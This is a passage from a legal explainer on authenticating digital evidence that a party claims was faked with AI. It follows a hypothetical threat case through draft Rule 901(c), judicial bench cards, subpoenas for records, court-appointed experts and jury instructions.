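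In the survey, 82 percent of judges who had never faced a challenge said they would require some initial showing from the person denying an item. Of those who said what they would require, 35 percent would accept a good argument, 42 percent wanted some minimal evidence, such as an affidavit, and only 3 percent wanted an expert. Draft Rule 901(c) would therefore be stricter on people who deny an item than many judges would be without it. Among judges who had never faced a challenge, 55 percent wanted a new rule, compared with 5 of the 15 who had, though 15 judges are too few to draw much from the difference.

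### One defendant framed, the other guilty

Suppose Marsh has only a screenshot and her own testimony, and Cole has no money for an expert. Cole would say the message is fake whether somebody else used a chatbot to write the threat or he wrote it himself and is lying.

A judge who has only the screenshot, Marsh's word and Cole's denial can't tell these cases apart, so every approach treats the two men alike. Under Rule 901 today, the jury sees the message in both cases, and the innocent man has to hope that the jury doubts Marsh. Under the *M.S.* approach, the judge would probably exclude the message in both, which saves the innocent man but may free the guilty one. Under draft Rule 901(c), an unsupported claim of fakery fails, so the jury sees the message in both.

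Innocent and guilty defendants who deny writing a message will get different outcomes only if somebody gets the records. Suppose the network's logs show that the threat to Marsh came from the tablet Cole had reported missing. If the judge accepts this as enough to open an inquiry, the prosecutor has to prove that Cole probably wrote the message, and may well fail. If Cole is guilty and the logs show that the threat came from the phone in his pocket, he loses his challenge to the message.

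| Version of Cole | Rule 901 today | *M.S.* approach | Draft Rule 901(c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framed, with only a denial | Jury sees the message | Probably excluded | Jury sees the message |
| Guilty, with only a denial | Jury sees the message | Probably excluded | Jury sees the message |
| Framed, and the logs point to the lost tablet | Jury sees the message and the logs | Excluded | Probably excluded |
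| Guilty, and the logs point to his phone | Jury sees the message and the logs | Probably admitted | Jury sees the message and the logs |

Some invented numbers illustrate the errors each approach would produce. Suppose defendants deny 100 messages, 90 of them real and 10 fake, all offered without an expert. Excluding every message would protect 10 innocent people but lose 90 real messages. Under the draft, suppose half the framed defendants and a tenth of the guilty ones can point to something specific, so the judge looks into 5 fakes and 9 real messages. If she decides correctly 80 percent of the time, she excludes 4 fakes and about 2 real messages. The jury still sees 6 of the 10 fakes, 5 of them because the defendants could not make the initial showing.

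The higher threshold itself adds little to the prosecution's burden. If a prosecutor can't persuade a judge that Cole probably wrote a threat, a jury should not be sure of it beyond a reasonable doubt. The problem with the draft is that an innocent person may find it hard to reach that threshold.

### A forger who doesn't use AI

The lower threshold would apply to a fake made without AI, because draft Rule 901(c) would not cover it. For example, a forger could save a friend's number under the victim's name and photograph a text from that friend.

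Cole might have to show which tool the forger used, and he is the person least likely to know. If the judge thinks there is a 40 percent chance that Cole wrote the threat, the jury won't see it when there is evidence that his roommate used a chatbot to forge it, but will see it when the evidence is that the roommate typed it, even though the harm to Cole is the same.

The committee limited the draft to generative AI on Delfino's advice. She argued that broader wording could burden parties who offer ordinary material, such as an automatic transcript or security footage sharpened by software. Capra added that standard tools catch older kinds of fakes more easily. That may be true of a doctored video, but a photograph of a real screen showing a false contact name has no editing for a tool to find.

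The rule could instead cover any digital item that someone fabricated, by whatever means. A sharpened video is not a fabrication, so Delfino's example would stay outside it. An earlier draft was closer to this. The version the committee considered in November 2024, described in UIC Law Library's *A Deepfake Evidentiary Rule (Just in Case)*, concerned fabricated or altered electronic evidence. The objection is that more disputes would need a hearing, but the opponent would still have to make a showing first. In May the committee said it wanted advice on whether to cover all AI or only generative AI, but neither option would cover the renamed contact.

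### When the defendant must go first

Under the draft, a criminal defendant would have to offer evidence before the prosecutor had to meet the higher threshold. This probably doesn't violate the presumption of innocence, because it affects only what the jury sees, and the prosecutor must still prove guilt. But prosecutors can get warrants for accounts and phones, while the defendant may have only the printout.

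The draft doesn't make clear whether the defendant's own word is enough. If Cole swears that he never spoke the words in a voice note that sounds exactly like him, a juror who believed him could conclude that someone had cloned his voice. By the logic of the reasonable juror test, the judge should not ask whether he is telling the truth. With a text message, the same oath shows only that someone else wrote it, perhaps without AI, so an innocent defendant could find it easier to challenge a fake recording than a fake text.

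A defendant could testify about whether the item is real without much of the usual risk. Under Rule 104, he can ask to testify on a preliminary question out of the jury's hearing, and doing so does not open him to cross-examination on the rest of the case. It is less certain whether prosecutors could use that testimony against him later.

Capra's list of supporting facts would help such a defendant more than any other part of the draft. Without an expert, Cole can show that Marsh has produced only a screenshot, that his tablet was missing, or that the roommate had threatened him. None of these should be enough alone, since many real messages also reach court as screenshots and a guilty man could point to that. But in a criminal case, a sworn denial of the particular message together with one such fact should be enough for an inquiry. A guilty man who gets a hearing this way gains only the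 hearing, and the prosecutor can answer with the logs.

The draft could also hurt a defendant who offers the disputed item. Suppose Cole offers a text in which Marsh admits inventing the threat, and the prosecutor presents evidence that AI made it. Cole would then have to prove that the text was probably real, without a prosecutor's power to search Marsh's phone. In *Chambers v. Mississippi* (1973), the Supreme Court held that a state could not use its evidence rules to exclude important and trustworthy defense evidence, so a judge might sometimes have to admit the text anyway.

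### Where the committee stood after October

By May the committee had agreed on two principles. A party should not be entitled to an inquiry merely for claiming that an item is a deepfake, and a proponent who faces real evidence of fabrication should have to meet a higher standard. The committee had not agreed that a rule was needed, and it put that question to the experts who spoke at its October 15 meeting in Boston.

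The committee still had not approved the draft when Brinsa wrote about the meeting five days later. Its chair, Judge Jesse Furman, had said a year's delay was reasonable to get the rule right. Law360 later reported that officials were moving toward shelving the AI rules, which suggests the delay could be longer. If the committee approved the draft for comment in spring 2027, it could take effect on December 1, 2029 at the earliest, under the schedule Capra described. Until then, federal judges will apply the reasonable juror test, and New York judges will have to work out how much suspicion *M.S.* requires.

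## What steps should a judge take when a post is disputed?

Judges can act without waiting for a new rule, because several organizations have published guidance on handling disputed items under the existing ones. In the United States, the National Center for State Courts, a nonprofit that supports state courts, and the Thomson Reuters Institute have issued bench cards, which are short lists of questions for a judge to consider. According to the National Center for State Courts' *AI-generated evidence*, the cards cover an item's source, its metadata, its chain of custody (who has held it and when) and ways to verify it. *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines* (Mach, 2026) reports that the council, which oversees Canada's federal judges, released its own guidance on October 20.

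Both groups distinguish evidence whose makers disclose their use of AI from evidence that one side presents as genuine and the other calls fake. The threat Nina Marsh received is in the second category. The Canadian council adds a third, "indirect" AI evidence, such as a sworn statement drafted with a chatbot. Many people who apply for protective orders write their own papers, so judges will probably see many such statements. Lee explains that the council wants judges to ask whether the person reviewed the statement and can separate what she knows from what the software wrote.

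The American card on disputed items has nine questions, according to BGR's *AI Generated Evidence Is Finding Its Way Into Courtrooms*, and encourages forensic verification. The Canadian council puts more weight on the witness, asking who is bringing the item forward and whether that person can say that it shows what happened. It also warns judges against trusting their own eyes and treats a detector's result only as an aid. The Canadian approach is more practical for a busy court because questioning a witness doesn't require paying for forensic work.

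The table shows how a judge could apply this advice to Marsh's complaint against Ray Cole, who says a chatbot generated the threat. No one has tested the whole sequence. The last column gives the support for each step.

| When | What the judge does | What supports the step |
|---|---|---|
| First day | Looks at the message on the phone, makes a short order, tells both sides to keep their devices | Judgment |
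| Within two weeks | Hears both sides and asks Cole for his reasons | Judgment |
| Before trial | Gets the phone record, then the login records | Real cases in which such records exposed a fake or confirmed an author |
| If a technical question remains | Appoints a neutral examiner for a narrow task | Tests of extraction software, but judgment on whether to appoint |
| Weeks before trial | Holds a hearing without the jury and gives reasons | Experiments on how hard it is to forget false evidence |
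| At trial | Instructs the jury | Judgment |

### The first day

Marsh has no lawyer when she asks a state judge for a protective order. Her evidence is a screenshot of a message that appears to be from Cole, who isn't in court. The judge can ask her to open the conversation on her phone, scroll back through it, and open the sender's profile while a clerk writes down the username. This takes two minutes and would reveal a doctored image or a friend's number saved under Cole's name, but not an impostor who had access to Cole's account.

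The judge should also note which facts Marsh can vouch for. Lee says the Canadian council warns about carefully worded phrases such as "I received this video from another person," which show that a witness has a file but not that it is genuine. Marsh can swear that the message arrived on her phone but not that Cole typed it. Magistrates who decide on arrests face the same problem, and the National Center for State Courts' *Evaluating acknowledged AI-generated evidence* points them to separate guidance on digital evidence in warrant applications.

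If the judge believes Marsh, she should order Cole to stay away, but only for a short time. Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 65(b) offers a model. A restraining order that a federal judge issues without hearing the other side generally lasts no more than 14 days, and the other side can ask the court to end it on two days' notice. Many state protective order laws allow a longer wait before the other side is heard.

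The same order should tell both of them to keep their phones, turn off automatic deletion, and not reset or trade in any device. Preserving this evidence is the most urgent step because a deleted log may be gone for good. Marsh should keep her phone with her, since she may need it to call for help. The Canadian council encourages parties to preserve native files early if they can reasonably expect a dispute. Police can make a network preserve an account's records for 90 days and renew the request once, but Marsh and Cole need a subpoena or a court order.

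### The second look

Ten days later, Cole appears and says AI made the message. The judge should ask why he thinks so. Lee lists reasons the Canadian council would take seriously: unexplained edits, gaps in a file's history, a missing original, or a motive to fabricate.

*Deepfakes on trial* (Runyon, 2025) reports Maura Grossman's suggestion that judges ask whether the evidence is too good to be true, whether the original or the device is missing, and whether the explanation for its absence is complicated or implausible. These are reasonable questions, but an honest person may have broken their phone, and real threats are sometimes so explicit that they seem too good to be true as evidence. A judge who treated a "yes" as proof of forgery would get some cases badly wrong.

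Cole has a police report about his lost tablet, and he says his roommate knew the password. That is specific enough for the judge to look further. Judge Erica Yew recommends ordering people to appear in person when necessary, and the roommate is a good candidate for such an order. Nobody doubts who Marsh is, so she could testify by video if she is afraid of Cole.

The judge should extend the no-contact order, which is a small burden on Cole if he didn't write the message. If the parties are former spouses, she should delay decisions that are harder to undo, such as a change of custody. She can also, as family courts often do, require the parents to use one messaging service that keeps its own record. That wouldn't stop someone from faking an ordinary text, but police would have a reason to check the text before arresting anyone over it.

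*Artificial Intelligence and Evidentiary Issues* (Nickodem and Heinle, 2026), a training handout for North Carolina district court judges, describes a similar problem. A man is accused of leaving a threatening voicemail days before a fire at his former girlfriend's home. He says she is good with AI and made the voicemail to frame him. The handout has questions about who has the burden and how the judge will know whether AI made the voicemail, followed by blank lines for the answers.

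### Getting the records

A prosecutor charges Cole with making the threat. The judge should see that the parties get the records in this order, because each answer shows whether they need the next one:

1. A technician compares the screenshot with the conversation stored on Marsh's phone and copies that conversation.
2. The network produces the login and session records for the account on the day of the threat.
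3. The internet provider identifies the customer who had the connection.
4. If the account is Cole's, the parties look at his devices, the roommate's, and any chatbot histories.

If Marsh's phone contains no such message and no trace of a deleted one, the case may end at the first step. The technician should copy only the conversation, because a full copy would include details of Marsh's private life that the defense may be entitled to see. This concern is common in trials over gender-based violence, where defendants often deny writing digital messages. Dunn and Aikenhead's *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You are a Dog* examines how Canadian criminal courts handle such disputes.

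The police can get a warrant for most of this. Cole's lawyer can ask the judge for a subpoena that requires the network to deliver the login records before trial. *United States v. Nixon* (1974) limits such subpoenas in federal cases to material that is relevant, admissible and specifically identified. A request for one account's sessions on one evening should easily meet that standard.

Suppose the records show that the threat came from Cole's real account on the missing tablet, over the apartment's internet connection. Cole's phone shows that he was home at the time, and so was his roommate.

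### When nobody can afford an expert

The records in this case are fairly clear, but in others someone has to interpret a damaged phone or a strange log entry. *AI and the Courts* (2024), from the National Center for State Courts, advised judges that they might need to require expert testimony. The Center now also suggests that judges consider appointing a neutral expert when the technology is complex or an item's authenticity is unclear.

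Federal Rule of Evidence 706 lets a judge appoint an expert. The expert reports her findings to both sides, and either side can cross-examine her. Public funds can pay for her in a criminal case, but in most civil cases the parties pay in whatever shares the judge sets. In *Deepfakes in Court*, Gao, Pulice, Subrahmanian and their co-authors say that the cost is usually prohibitive and that courts have no money of their own for it. Their example was a hypothetical lawsuit between presidential candidates, and the cost would be far harder for a couple in family court to meet.

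Heaton and colleagues also warn that courts could slow drastically if every disputed voicemail, video or screenshot needed a forensic investigation. Suppose a court gets five disputes a week and its only examiner needs two days for each. She finishes two or three a week, so after six months about 65 disputes are waiting, and a new one has to wait about six months. A protective order dispute can't wait that long. If the examiner instead spends an hour on each case, comparing the same conversation on two phones, she can finish the week's five cases in a day.

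Courts should therefore pay for small, specific tasks, such as checking whether a phone holds a message and which account sent it. A county could share one technician among its family courts, and judges could save full examinations for cases where the result might send someone to prison or decide custody. In a federal criminal case, a defense lawyer can also ask for a publicly paid expert without telling the prosecutor, so she can investigate a weak theory without revealing it.

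Judges can't yet rely on free software to detect AI-generated posts. *Building tool to help courts spot AI-generated evidence is 'challenging'* (Loriggio, 2026) describes a tool that a Canadian team, co-directed by Grossman, is building for the courts. It combines several algorithms that vote on whether AI made an item. Grossman tried it twice on real-life material, and both times the algorithms disagreed too much to be useful. Gao and colleagues tested four video detectors on older deepfakes, and each missed between 71 and 99 percent of the fakes, depending on the set.

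When neither side has a lawyer, the judge has to ask the questions herself, in ordinary words. Few people can answer a question about "chain of custody," so she can ask "Is this the phone the message came to, and has anyone else used it?" instead. She should ask both sides the same kinds of questions. This takes more of her time than listening to lawyers, but much less than a second hearing.

### Notice, the hearing and the ruling

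Gao and colleagues think the current rules are adequate if judges raise the problem early. In a federal civil case, the parties would identify disputed items when they confer under Rule 26(f) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, and the judge would set deadlines at a Rule 16 conference. The parties would then gather evidence before a hearing held well ahead of trial. Matthewman, the chief magistrate judge of the federal court in southern Florida, thinks judges also need new rules and procedures.

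The Louisiana Legislature's *Act No. 250* (2025) requires a party in a civil case who reasonably suspects that the other side's exhibits are false to say so at the pretrial conference or at a hearing on whether to admit them. The act covers exhibits altered "by any means," so it would also reach a screenshot faked without AI. It requires only that the party raise the concern, although BGR reports that suspected evidence must be confirmed as authentic before a court can admit it.

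Criminal defendants are different because they generally don't have to reveal their defense. But the Supreme Court upheld a Florida rule requiring notice of an alibi in *Williams v. Florida* (1970), so a similar rule for claims of AI fabrication would probably be constitutional. Even without such a rule, the judge can set a deadline for motions to exclude the message, but she should not stop Cole's lawyer from arguing at trial that the prosecutor never proved who was holding the tablet.

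At the hearing, with no jury present, Marsh describes how she received the message, the technician confirms that it was on her phone, and the prosecutor offers the network's certified logs. Cole testifies about the tablet. The Canadian council tells judges to consider three questions separately: whether the item is what its proponent says it is, whether the court can rely on it for its purpose, and how much it matters alongside the other evidence.

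Suppose the judge thinks there is a 60 percent chance that Cole wrote the message. Cole wanted the lawsuit dropped and was at home, but his roommate was also there, knew the password, and had quarreled with him. The judge should admit both the threat and "The tires were me," because even the stricter hearsay decisions require only that Cole more likely than not wrote the words.

Gao and colleagues would also have the judge consider the harm an item would do if it turned out to be fake, and use Rule 403 to exclude some items that a reasonable juror could find authentic. They cite experiments in which doctored video made people more likely to confess to things they hadn't done, or to sign statements accusing others of cheating. That's a good reason for caution with video but a weaker one for a 15-word text, and excluding the message here would effectively end the prosecution.

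The judge should explain her ruling in writing or on the record. She should name the records she relied on and say that she has not decided who wrote the message. If Cole appeals, the higher court can then see what she weighed.

### Instructing the jury

Gao and colleagues also cite research indicating that false information keeps influencing people after a correction because the correction competes with the original in memory instead of erasing it. Telling jurors to forget a message they have already read is therefore a poor remedy, and this is the best argument for holding the hearing before trial.

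The National Center for State Courts' *AI evidence in jury trials* announces a webinar that considered whether courts need new jury instructions on AI. The Canadian council suggests that judges consider limiting instructions when technology makes evidence look more precise than it is. In Cole's case, the judge could say:

> The prosecution says Ray Cole wrote this message. I let you see it, but that doesn't mean he wrote it. The network's records identify the account and the device that sent it, but they don't show who was using the device. People can use AI to imitate someone's writing. That possibility alone is no reason to reject the message, so you should consider whether any evidence suggests it happened here. The prosecution must prove that Mr. Cole sent the message, and he doesn't have to prove that somebody else did.

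This wording warns jurors about imitation without encouraging them to doubt everything. Its effect on their decisions is unknown, but researchers could test it fairly cheaply with mock juries.

The jury acquits Cole. A sixty percent chance that he sent the threat is well short of proof beyond a reasonable doubt, and neither the logs nor the wording of the message showed which man had the tablet. A judge in many states could still grant Marsh a protective order, because the standard there is only that Cole more likely than not sent the threat. California requires "clear and convincing" evidence for an order in a civil harassment case like this one, so Marsh would probably lose there. If she wins in another state, the judge should keep the order short and limited to contact, because there is a substantial chance that Cole is innocent.

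### What lawyers must check

Marsh's lawyer wants to use the threat in the lawsuit over the catering business. In Louisiana, the lawyer would first have to use reasonable diligence to verify it. If she "should have known" that an exhibit was false and offered it without saying so, she could face contempt of court and professional discipline. Mondaq's *AI Meets the Courtroom* points out that the Louisiana act, which took effect on August 1, 2025, doesn't define reasonable diligence, so the courts will have to.

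For a screenshot, diligence should mean looking at the conversation on the client's phone, asking who else had access to it, and saving an exported copy. Requiring an expert for every screenshot would make it too expensive for clients to prove real threats. In civil cases only, the act also requires parties to disclose exhibits they know or have reason to know are false. That duty could apply to people without lawyers. The act is too new for anyone to know whether it has kept fakes out of court.

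Elsewhere, lawyers' duties generally depend on what they know. Rule 3.3 of the American Bar Association's model rules bars a lawyer from offering evidence she knows is false. If she later learns that an exhibit was false, she must take reasonable steps to correct it, including telling the court if necessary. Judges can also punish the client, as in *Mendones*. The Canadian council notes that judges and prosecutors in Canada can already use contempt, perjury and obstruction charges.

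Official guidance for judges in England, quoted by Taylor Wessing (2025), says that "Courts and tribunals have always had to handle forgeries." New Law Journal's *Faking it?* (2025) discusses two leading cases. In *Arrow Nominees v Blackledge* (2000), the Court of Appeal threw out a shareholder's claim because the man behind it had forged documents and kept lying about them. In *Takhar v Gracefield* (2019), the UK Supreme Court let a woman try to overturn a judgment by proving that someone had forged her signature, even though she might have discovered the forgery before trial. That remedy matters for anyone who loses a case because of a fake and finds the proof later. In American federal courts, a party normally has one year to reopen a civil judgment because of the other side's fraud.

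Ontario plans to exclude undisclosed AI material instead of relying only on punishment. *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) reports that under the proposed civil rules, if a court finds that an item is undisclosed AI content, it would presume the item inadmissible. Peter Lauwers, the judge who chairs the drafting committee, expected a revised text in November. As described, the presumption could keep out genuine evidence in a case like Marsh's. If Cole had asked a chatbot to write the threat and then sent it, the message would be undisclosed AI content, and Marsh would have to overcome the presumption to use it against him, even though the threat was real. The rule should apply only to AI-made items that misrepresent who wrote or said something.
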